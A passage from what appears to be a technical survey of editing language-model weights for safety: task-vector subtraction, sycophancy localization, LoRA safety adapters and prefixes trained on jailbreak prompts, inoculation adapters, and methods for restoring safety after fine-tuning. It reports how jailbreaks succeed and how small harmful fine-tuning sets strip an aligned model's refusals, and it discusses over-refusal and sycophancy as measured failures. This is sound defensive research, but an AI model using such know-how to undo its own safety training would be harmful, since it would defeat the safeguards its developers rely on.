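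If an expert row is (10, 0) and an anti-expert row is (3, 4), scaling them to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (1.6, 0.8). The part of (3, 4) along that direction is (4, 2), which leaves a remainder of (−1, 2). Subtracting the whole anti-expert row at full strength would turn the expert row into (7, −4), losing some of what the expert had learned. Subtracting only the remainder gives (11, −2), which slightly strengthens what the expert had learned. This strengthening happens in general, because the remainder always points partly away from the expert's row unless the rows are parallel.

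That probably explains why the method tolerates high strengths. Direct subtraction made LLaMA-7B's text repetitive above λ = 0.6, and one answer already repeated itself at 0.6. With extraction, Hu, Li and colleagues could use λ = 2. On 200 instructions, half of them toxic, the expert gave toxic answers 12.5% of the time. Direct subtraction at its best setting reduced this to 10.0%, and extraction reduced it to 6.0%. The last two figures represent 20 and 12 answers, so the difference could be due to chance, although a second expert showed the same pattern (16.0% with direct subtraction and 10.5% with extraction).

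Hu, Li and colleagues warn that the matrix left after subtraction may have too high a rank to store as a small adapter. This is a minor problem for a single subtraction, because each row of the new matrix is a weighted sum of one expert row and one anti-expert row. Two rank-16 adapters therefore produce a matrix of rank 32 at most.

In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) compute the singular value decomposition of the base model's weights, project the task vector onto the resulting components, and separate the components that carry general knowledge from those that carry unwanted knowledge. They then subtract only the unwanted components. They report that this removes bias, toxicity and memorized text better than earlier task arithmetic. *Geometry of Values* (2026) applies the same idea to ethical preferences, separating instruction directions from preference directions before recombining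 them.

In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) address a different weakness of subtraction, its sensitivity to training settings. Changing the learning rate, for instance, could shift accuracy on the target task by up to 15 points. They therefore fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of the model on the same unwanted data with different settings. They then average the task vector entries that have the same sign in every copy and set the rest to zero. For example, the task vectors (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), (0.5, −0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, −0.3, 0.1) combine into (0.4, −0.2, 0).

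In the experiments, 5–10% of entries had the same sign in every copy and were kept. If signs were coin flips, 30 copies would agree on about two entries in a billion, so the agreement reflects something every copy learned from the data. On a small CLIP model, subtracting the combined vector lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 48.13% to 20.76%, while the best single vector lowered it to 23.63%. ImageNet accuracy was about the same, at 60.36% with the combined vector and 60.60% with the single one.

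But sign agreement alone can't separate toxicity from grammar. Thirty models fine-tuned on toxic comments would all learn the comments' style too, and the entries that encode that style might agree in sign just as well. Kim and colleagues tested image models, where the control scores suggest that the filter preserves other abilities. For toxic text, the filter might need to be combined with one of the methods that use a reference.

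### Sycophancy and the single-layer finding

The behavior may also depend on a part of the model small enough to edit directly. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, 2026) examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on the dominant singular directions of one feed-forward matrix. Weakening the strongest direction steadily reduced sycophancy, and amplifying that direction made the model sycophantic on neutral prompts.

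Noël's method needs no fine-tuning or contrasting examples. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), computed from the weights alone, to choose which layer to edit. The edit's strength α must stay far below 1/SNR. On one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Stronger edits damaged other abilities, and the damage was not proportional to the edit's strength. The method also classifies models as localized, weakly localized or distributed to predict whether editing one layer will work.

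Other work from 2026 suggests that sycophancy is spread more widely through the model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that adding certain directions to a model's activations reproduced most of the behavior, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed it by less than 7%, apparently because the model carries the signal in several places. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) points to a different component, the attention heads. These findings need not contradict Noël, since weakening a weight matrix is a different intervention from deleting a direction in the activations, and one layer can be a good place to intervene without being the only place that matters. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) warns that even training only a few neurons can easily go too far and cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

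### When the behavior shares weights with a wanted ability

All of these methods remove some of the guesswork in plain negation, but they need more from the developer. The decomposition requires other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, the probe requires labeled examples and access to activations, and sign agreement requires many training runs. Even when the developer can identify the layer from the weights alone, they still have to choose the strength of the edit and test the model for damage, which requires validation data for both the unwanted behavior and the abilities worth keeping.

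A poor choice of reference models can make the decomposition fail in two ways. If no reference model uses a valuable ability, the method treats that ability as unique to the toxic vector and subtracts it. If a reference model shares the unwanted behavior, the method preserves it. The "uncensored" models in the pool of Damirchi and colleagues could conceivably cause this second failure for some kinds of offensive text.

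*Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that plain negation (subtracting a task vector) leaves the model's error on other tasks close to its original level if the cosines between task vectors are all small. The guarantee weakens as the vectors become more aligned, and some unwanted behaviors overlap heavily with useful ones.

Sycophancy is the clearest example of an unwanted behavior that overlaps with a general ability, because a model that adopts a user's false claim is doing something close to what it should do when a reliable source corrects it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether the two behaviors can be separated in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each weight *w* by −*w*(∂ℓ/∂*w*), an estimate of how much the error ℓ on sycophantic answers would rise if *w* were set to zero. They excluded weights that mattered for neutral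 questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and scores on the usual control tasks of reading, factual recall and coding barely changed. But the models also accepted corrections from experts, reference works and tools less often, even when their first answer was wrong. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the original and reliable-source sets are related but far from identical.

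The same trade-off appears in larger models without any weight editing. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, while they accepted warranted corrections from a credible source 27% and 98% of the time, respectively. Shapira and colleagues expect that reducing sycophancy without making models less likely to accept warranted corrections will probably take targeted training that changes how the model represents the two behaviors.

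## Safety adapters trained to correct a flaw

Subtracting a task vector makes bad answers less likely, but it gives the model no example of a good one. A developer who makes a safety adapter starts from the good answers and trains a small LoRA module to produce them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that make the model misbehave, often from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model.
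2. Write a safe response to each prompt.
3. Freeze the model's weights and train only the matrices A and B to produce those responses.
4. Attach the trained adapter to the model.

In step 3, the optimization program minimizes the usual training error on the safe responses,

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *yₜ* is the *t*-th word of the safe response, and *p* is the probability that the model gives that word with the adapter attached. If *g* is the gradient of this error with respect to a layer's output, then the gradients for the two matrices are g(Ax)ᵀ for B and (Bᵀg)xᵀ for A. B starts at zero, so the first update changes only B, and A begins to change after that.

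Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, using about 4,000 jailbreak prompts from the public dataset SafeEdit. The prompts use 15 types of attack and cover nine kinds of unsafe content, including privacy violations and illegal activity. SafeEdit's creators had GPT-4 write a safe response to each prompt, then used a classifier to find responses that were still unsafe and corrected those by hand.

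### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Mou and colleagues trained adapters for three instruction-following models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the weights of each model, once on the safety data alone and once on a mixture with 12,000 general examples. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and three control scores. MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems.

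| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | MMLU | MT-Bench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpatched | 18.30% | 54.48 | 7.43 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.05% | 9.34 | 6.06 | 32.6 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 7.10 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45% | 53.49 | 7.31 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unpatched | 40.05% | 70.43 | 7.65 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.05% | 67.22 | 6.64 | 60.4 |
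| All weights, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84 | 6.80 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.80% | 69.47 | 7.64 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B, unpatched | 56.70% | 56.81 | 6.55 | 10.0 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.00% | 6.25 | 3.08 | 0.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 29.35% | 55.50 | 5.83 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.15% | 53.36 | 6.20 | 12.6 |

On Llama, the adapter stopped nearly all of the attacks and lowered the MMLU score by about one point. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same data stopped slightly more attacks but severely lowered the MMLU score. Adding general examples to the data restored that score, but most of the attacks succeeded again.

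More attacks still succeeded with the Qwen adapter, although it cut the success rate on two other collections of harmful prompts from about 35% to about 1%. Qwen's control scores hardly changed with the adapter. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen's mathematics score by about 10 points, whether or not the training data included general examples.

The adapter lowered Mistral's MMLU score by 6.1% and its MT-Bench score by 5.3% in relative terms, while the corresponding losses on Llama and Qwen were all below 2%. Mistral's coding performance was unaffected, and its mathematics performance improved slightly. The adapter was still by far a better choice for Mistral than full fine-tuning on safety data, which left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

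The training method mattered as well as the choice of LoRA. When Mou and colleagues trained adapters with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, the attack success rate fell only to 11.15% on Llama and 29.40% on Qwen. These adapters preserved general ability about as well as the others, so their main drawback was weaker safety.

The comparison is limited because it shows each method at only one stopping point. Full fine-tuning on safety data continued until almost no attack succeeded, and a shorter run might have kept more ability. Mou and colleagues report trying different learning rates, and used one ten times higher for LoRA because lower rates trained it too slowly. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B, where the adapter cut the WildJailbreak rate from 29.55% to 6.10% but lowered MMLU by 2.2 points and MATH-500 by 3.8. Small losses on 7-billion-weight models therefore don't guarantee smaller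 losses on larger models.

### Over-refusal

All 4,000 training examples end in a safe response to a harmful request, so a model could fit them by refusing everything. The MMLU scores suggest that full fine-tuning came close to this. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, but the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.34% and Mistral 6.25%. A model can score that far below chance only if it usually fails to pick an option. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, and when they read the models' output they found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Llama's coding score fell only from 68.63 to 66.28. Most of the apparent loss of knowledge was probably over-refusal or a failure to follow the answer format.

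Llama's adapter clearly avoided this extreme, since its MMLU score stayed near 54. But over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, and exam questions rarely do. Mou and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate for their adapters, although WildJailbreak's 2,210 prompts include benign ones that look like attacks. Every success rate they report on it is a multiple of 0.05%, or one prompt in 2,000, so they apparently left the benign ones out. Without an over-refusal rate, the adapter's 0.45% on Llama could have come with a fair number of unnecessary refusals.

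### The orthogonal-subspace explanation

Mou and colleagues explain the mild side effects geometrically. For an input x, the adapter's output is BAx, where A determines which inputs the adapter responds to and B determines what it adds to the layer's output. Suppose A has the single row (0, 1). An ordinary input of (3, 0) gives Ax = 0, so the adapter adds nothing. A jailbreak input of (3, 2) gives Ax = 2, so the adapter pushes the layer's output toward a refusal. An adapter would not change ordinary behavior if ordinary inputs were always perpendicular to the rows of A.

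They tested a version of this idea on the weights. A singular value decomposition of the original matrix W gives the input directions that W amplifies most, and the same calculation for the weight change ΔW gives the input directions that the patch responds to. If the columns of V₀ and V_Δ are the eight strongest directions of each, then the condition for no interference is

V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

Each entry of this product is the cosine of the angle between a patch direction and an original direction. The largest entries were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

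The low LoRA figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, and the largest of 10,000 such cosines would be around 0.06, so overlap below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. The figure also covers only eight of the 4,096 input directions, while the derivation requires W to map all of the patch's directions to zero, which a full-rank matrix never does. The high figure for full fine-tuning is more informative because chance can't explain it.

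A more direct test is whether the patch changes how the model processes ordinary requests. Mou and colleagues ran 400 benign and jailbreak instructions through the models and measured how far the activations moved. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA generally moved them less on benign instructions and more on jailbreaks, as the explanation predicts, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. They also trained adapters on finance and coding examples. These overlapped more with Llama's original directions than the safety adapter did, and they did more damage to general ability. This pattern is also consistent with the explanation, but three adapters are a small sample.

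Mistral is the obvious test of the explanation, because the same method did more damage there. Greater overlap between its adapter and the original directions would support the explanation, but if the overlap was just as low, something else must have caused the damage. Mou and colleagues discuss the geometry of Qwen and Llama but not of Mistral, so the explanation remains untested there. Mistral also began with the highest attack success rate of the three models, and a larger correction may simply do more damage.

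### Adding new attacks in rounds

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so a developer rarely has all the failing prompts at the start. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing the 15 attack types into three groups and adding one group per round. The last column of the table comes from their main experiment, which used all 15 types at once.

| Measure | Unpatched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All at once |
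|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildJailbreak attacks | 18.30% | 10.80% | 5.75% | 1.50% | 0.45% |
| Llama, MMLU | 54.48 | 54.06 | 53.54 | 53.70 | 53.49 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak attacks | 40.05% | 32.55% | 21.70% | 14.55% | 7.80% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 70.43 | 70.18 | 70.00 | 69.83 | 69.47 |

Each round of LoRA improved safety and lowered MMLU scores only slightly. Over the same rounds, full fine-tuning with DPO lowered Llama's MMLU score to 44.65 and still let 8.65% of the attacks succeed. But two to three times as many attacks succeeded after three rounds of LoRA as after a single round on all the data. Each round added both more examples and new attack types, so the experiment doesn't show which produced the improvement.

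Mou and colleagues don't make clear what they did with the adapter between rounds. They write of training "an additional patch" each time, which would mean stacking separate adapters, but they also describe adding attack types to the data incrementally, which could mean further training of one adapter. Retraining from scratch on all the data collected so far seems less likely, because by round 3 that would have used the same data as the single-round experiment and, with the same settings, should have given nearly the same result.

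With stacked adapters, an operator who finds a problem with the round-2 fix can detach the round-2 adapter, but the round-3 adapter was trained on top of it and may behave differently without it. If the developer instead kept training a single adapter, the operator can only undo the round-2 fix by restoring a saved copy from round 1, which also removes the round-3 fix.

This experiment used attacks fixed in advance. Mou and colleagues note that a real attacker would adapt to the patched model, and they leave testing against adaptive attacks to future work.

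### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often add safety training after teaching a model to reason. This tends to make the model reason worse, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Mou and colleagues tested only ordinary instruction-following models.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained LoRA adapters for reasoning models on datasets of refusals. They report that the adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning ability close to its original level. The result held across several model sizes and architectures, two safety benchmarks, and four reasoning benchmarks covering mathematics, science and code.

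In one study, a rank-1 adapter was enough for the best balance of safety and reasoning. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the matrices in each feed-forward block, could work better than adapting the whole block, and changes to the middle layers were more effective than changes to early or late ones. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, however, very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more than higher ranks did, and Qwen2.5-14B did best at rank 16. The best rank seems to depend on the model and the data, so a developer should test several.

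Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue on theoretical grounds that LoRA works best when the new task is low-rank and the existing ability is high-rank. On this view, refusal is simple enough to need only a few directions, while reasoning is spread over so many that a small adapter can't disturb much of it. This is compatible with the orthogonal-subspace explanation but doesn't require the adapter to avoid the model's strongest directions.

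### Learned prefixes as a smaller patch

The prefix that Arif and colleagues trained is an even smaller patch than an adapter. It consists of 50 artificial word-vectors, which the model processes as it would an instruction, although they need not correspond to real words.

Arif and colleagues trained the prefix in two stages. They first trained it to reproduce the responses of a safer reference model. This kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level, and the patched model preferred the safe response to the unsafe one only about half the time. The second stage used DPO to train a preference for safe responses. DPO alone also lowered toxicity, but it badly degraded the text.

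The developer uses only the reference model's text, so that model need not be related to the one being patched. The patched Llama-2-7B gave at least one toxic answer to 18.3% of the test prompts when the reference was a safer Llama-2, and to 5.0% when it was Llama-3.

Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same data in the same two stages:

| Patch for Llama-2-7B | Trained numbers | Toxicity reduction | Added running time |
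|---|---|---|---|
| 50-vector prefix | 0.2 million | 69.23% | 2.5% |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 2.5 million | 69.23% | 22.5% |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 40.0 million | 73.08% | 24% |

The prefix reduces toxicity nearly as much as the larger rank-16 LoRA adapter, with about 1/200 as many parameters. The reductions of 69.23% and 73.08% correspond to final toxicity scores of 0.24 and 0.21, a small difference compared with the variation elsewhere in the paper. Llama-2-7B with a toxicity prefix has a toxic rate of 12.5% in one table and 43% in another, both based on 25 answers per prompt. A longer prefix of 100 vectors lowered the score to 0.14, so LoRA doesn't always reduce toxicity more than a prefix.

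The running times apply to attached adapters. A folded-in adapter would be faster than a prefix, which always occupies space in the model's input.

Prefixes can also damage general ability. On Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, the prefix cut the toxic rate from 88.3% to 1.7% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 49.4% to 44.0%. MMLU accuracy barely changed on Llama-2-7B (45.7% to 45.1%) and Llama-3-8B (66.0% to 65.9%), but Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 8.20 to 13.87, so the prefix still affected its writing.

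Arif and colleagues fine-tuned three models to follow instructions without safety training, which made them give harmful answers to 68–70% of HarmBench requests. A prefix reduced this to zero on all three models. It also reduced the success rate of three jailbreak methods from 100% to zero, including one in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. However, a prefix that made the model refuse everything would get the same scores, and these tests include no harmless requests to rule that out. For each model, the patched version and the safe reference model also have the same perplexity to four decimal places. Either both gave essentially the same stock refusals or one set of figures is a copying error.

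Prefixes also did poorly when Arif and colleagues tried to fix different flaws in turn. A prefix for toxicity alone left Llama-2-7B with a toxic rate of 43%. They then added a fix for gender bias in three ways:

- Averaging the toxicity prefix with a separately trained bias prefix brought the toxic rate back to 100%.
- Freezing the toxicity prefix and training a second one beside it gave 83%.
- Training the same prefix further, with half of the toxicity examples mixed in, gave 58%.

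After a third fix was added, for harmful requests, the toxic rate rose to 93% with stacked prefixes and 85% with further training. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that "simple concatenation composes specialists".

In the three-round experiment of Mou and colleagues, safety improved in every round, but each round taught the same behavior, refusing disguised harmful requests. The other experiment targeted avoiding toxic language, avoiding gendered words and refusing dangerous requests, which call for different kinds of output. The contrast suggests that repeated patching is much easier within one flaw than across several, though the two experiments also differ in the type of patch and the model.

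### Inoculation adapters

Safety adapters and prefixes repair a model that already has a flaw, while an inoculation adapter prevents a model from learning one. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) considers training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as fluent French answers that also give reckless advice. The developer wants the model to learn the French but not the recklessness, and has no version of the data without the reckless advice.

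The method has three stages. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter, B₀A₀, on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait. Next, they attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a new task adapter, BA, on the mixed data. During this stage, each adapted layer computes

h = Wx + B₀A₀x + BAx

Finally, they discard B₀A₀, and the released model computes Wx + BAx.

This can work because the push from training, 1 − *p* for a word of probability *p*, shrinks as the word becomes likelier. Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.1 to a word in some reckless advice. In ordinary fine-tuning the push would be 0.9, and the task adapter would soon learn recklessness. If the inoculation adapter has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1 and the task adapter learns little recklessness. In most of their experiments, Riché and colleagues found that the training error started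 lower with the inoculation adapter attached.

The developer trains a bad behavior into an adapter, as in negation, but then removes the adapter instead of subtracting its weights from the model's. The released model's weights therefore don't have to move past the base model in an untested direction.

Riché and colleagues tried the method in nine setups with models from 7 to 70 billion weights. The unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. In one setup, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 pieces of dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be malicious. The released model learned to answer in French about as well as a model trained with inoculation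 prompting, the main alternative, and showed less misalignment.

Inoculation prompting replaces the adapter with a system prompt that tells the model to show the unwanted trait during training. The developer removes the prompt afterward. The method fails if the model can't or won't follow the instruction. In a setup designed to show the difference, Riché and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so that *chat* becomes *jpjd*. The model couldn't write the cipher on request, and prompting didn't prevent it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though its training data contained no ordinary French.

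### Partial loss of the wanted trait

On average across the nine setups, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than any of the four alternatives. But it retained less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting and preventative steering did. Preventative steering adds a steering vector toward the unwanted trait during training.

Control experiments help explain the loss. A frozen adapter of random numbers had almost no effect, but an adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues suspect that the task adapter partly learns to depend on whatever was attached during training, so that removing it weakens everything learned while it was attached.

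They therefore tried two versions with gates, small trainable functions that turn the inoculation adapter down for inputs where it isn't needed:

h = Wx + B₀(g ⊙ A₀x) + BAx

Here *g* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This version retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. The other version also scales the task adapter by 1 − *g*, so one adapter weakens as the other strengthens. It retained about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data, but suppressed the unwanted trait only about as well as preventative steering. Gating also brought back some hidden triggers for the unwanted trait, which the basic version had largely avoided.

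These rankings are tentative because the results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals for the nine-setup averages are too wide to show how much better inoculation adapters are than the best alternative. Three of the nine setups used traits that prompts can't easily bring out, which lowers the average for inoculation prompting. But Riché and colleagues picked the best of three prompts for the alternatives in four setups, while they trained only one inoculation adapter per setup and kept it whatever the result.

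A developer must also know the unwanted trait in advance and have examples of it, though these need not resemble the task data. In the six setups where Riché and colleagues tested this, adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as adapters trained on conversations that resembled the task data. They didn't test over-refusal, but the method suits it well. A developer could first train an inoculation adapter on needless refusals, attach it while training the safety adapter, and check whether the finished patch still causes needless refusals.

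## Adding a safety vector to a model that fine-tuning has made unsafe

Fine-tuning can make a safe model unsafe, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming exercises, and school math. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions in CatQA, their set of 550 harmful questions. Afterward, the average was 33.6% with LoRA and 22.2% with full fine-tuning.

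Newer models have the same weakness. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write database queries, and its attack success rate rose from zero to 12.4%. Adding 100 harmful examples to harmless training data raised the rate to between 94% and 99% on three open models.

It is hard to predict how fine-tuning on harmless data will affect a model's safety. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve datasets and tested each version on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests. The original model answered 0.2% of them harmfully. The rate was 0.8% after training on news classification, but 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a general instruction set. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the damage so inconsistent across datasets and settings that they added harmful examples to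 study it.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. If so, a fairly small correction might restore the model's refusals.

### RESTA

RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic", treats the damage as a step backward along a known direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues write the fine-tuned weights as

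θ_fine-tuned = θ_aligned + δ_task − λδ_safe

Here δ_task is the change the developer wanted, δ_safe is the safety vector, and λ is the unknown amount of safety lost. (In this method the scaling coefficient is called γ, and λ has a different meaning from the one it had for task vectors.) Adding the safety vector back with weight γ gives

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + δ_task − (λ − γ)δ_safe

If γ equals λ, the last term disappears, and the model has both its new skill and its old safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every model. If a model had lost 0.7 of the safety vector (λ = 0.7), it would still be 0.2 short after the repair and would probably still answer some harmful requests. If it had lost only 0.3, it would end up with 0.2 too much, which could cause over-refusal or weaken the new skill.

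The weights alone don't determine λ, because any λ satisfies the first equation for some δ_task. The developer therefore has to find a good γ by testing repaired models. The method also assumes that all of the lost safety lies along δ_safe, since no value of γ can repair damage in another direction.

The obvious way to get a safety vector is to subtract the weights of the model before safety training from the weights after it. However, the same training usually makes a model more helpful too, so the difference would mix the two. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unaligned copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. They then computed

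δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

The unaligned copy remains helpful, so the difference between the two models should mostly reflect safety. The safety vector is the negative of an ordinary task vector for harmful compliance, so adding it is a form of negation. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the vector comes from one model and repairs others that developers have fine-tuned from it.

On three sets of harmful questions not used to make the vector, RESTA lowered the average harmful rate from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The paper's individual scores for full fine-tuning average somewhat higher, at 10.9% and 2.0%, but the improvement is about as large. The repair was weaker in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, the LoRA models' harmful rate fell only from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat.

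The repair reduced task performance by an average of 2.4% in the LoRA models and 0.5% in the fully fine-tuned models, in relative terms. In absolute terms, the LoRA models lost about 0.8 points, and the largest single loss was 1.2 points in programming, or two of the test's 164 problems. Setting γ too high would likely cause over-refusal, which Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure.

### Dropping and rescaling the changes

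The 5.1% figure also depends on DARE (drop and rescale), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the developer adds the safety vector, DARE sets each entry of the fine-tuning change, θ_fine-tuned − θ_aligned, to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3, the value that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, ten changes of 0.07 typically become three zeros and seven changes of 0.10, so the total stays at 0.70. In general, an entry δ is kept with probability 1 − *p* and rescaled to δ/(1 − *p*), so its expected value is still δ. Each layer output sums thousands of such entries, and the random errors largely cancel. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Yu's team could remove over 90% of the changes and still get performance competitive with ordinary fine-tuning.

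DARE preserves the average change, so there is little reason to expect it to restore safety by itself. It lowered the average CatQA rate only from 33.6% to 31.5% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 22.2% to 22.0% after full fine-tuning. Adding DARE to the safety vector lowered the LoRA rate from 13.2% to 12.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the zeroed entries give the safety vector more room to act. But on the other three tests, DARE helped the LoRA models and made the fully fine-tuned ones slightly worse, so the benefit is small and uncertain.

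### Correcting the fine-tuned update itself

RESTA keeps everything the model learned in fine-tuning and adds a counterweight. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the fine-tuned adapter instead. They project the weight changes in selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace", a set of directions in which changes are supposedly safe. The subspace comes from the difference

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

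where W_pretrained is the same weight matrix before alignment training. The idea is that changes along the directions of V should be compatible with safety. If the only safe direction is (1, 0), a change of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The projection deletes the 4 whether it was harmful or useful.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) also works layer by layer. It finds the layers where the fine-tuned model has departed from safe behavior and merges only those with the corresponding layers of a safety-aligned model. On models fine-tuned for math or medical questions, it merged 28 LoRA layers in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. Its reported balance of safety and task performance was better than that of RESTA or Safe LoRA. On Llama-3.1, the merged model scored 78.5% in math, higher than the fine-tuned model.

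CSULoRA shrinks suspect changes without deleting them. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use V to find safe directions for both the inputs and the outputs of each weight matrix. They then split the adapter's change BA into four parts: one that is safe on both sides, two that are safe on one side, and one that is safe on neither. They keep the first part unchanged and multiply each of the others by

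E_ref / (E_ref + E)

Here E is the sum of the squared entries in that part. E_ref is the same sum for the fully safe part, plus 5% of the total for all four parts. Suppose the fully safe part has a sum of 4 and the others have sums of 4, 1 and 1. The total is 10 and E_ref is 4.5, so the other part with a sum of 4 shrinks to 4.5/8.5, or 53%, of its original size, and the two parts with a sum of 1 shrink to 4.5/5.5, or 82%. This factor exactly solves the trade-off between staying close to the trained adapter and reducing the parts outside the safe directions. A final singular value decomposition turns the result back into an adapter of the original rank.

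Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared the methods on two small models that they had fine-tuned on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows attack success on AdvBench and the score on IFEval, which tests the skill they were training, following precise instructions.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B attacks | Llama-3.2-3B IFEval | Gemma-3-4B attacks | Gemma-3-4B IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
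| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6 | 2.5% | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 60.6% | 83.0 | 48.9% | 84.4 |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5 | 6.5% | 63.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9 | 4.0% | 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2 | 1.4% | 85.8 |

RESTA made both models much safer, but it left them worse at following instructions than before fine-tuning, a far worse result than on Llama-2. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but failed completely on Llama. It projects only layers that cross a threshold, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default threshold for both models, so a different setting might have helped. CSULoRA gave the lowest attack rate on both models, but on Llama it lost about 40% of the gain from fine-tuning.

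These attack rates come from a program that counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. It would also count an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. The comparison does not test for over-refusal. Both CSULoRA and Safe LoRA depend on the difference that Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided because it mixes safety with helpfulness. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that V is only a proxy for safety.

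### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues repair a damaged model by training it further on a single example for ten epochs. The example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The training takes a minute or two on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A two-level optimization procedure selected the example from 256 harmful questions with refusals. The inner level fine-tunes the damaged model on a candidate selection. The outer level searches for the selection that brings the model's answers to harmful questions closest to those of the original aligned model while keeping its answers on the new task the same. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals like the selected example lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal to write malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

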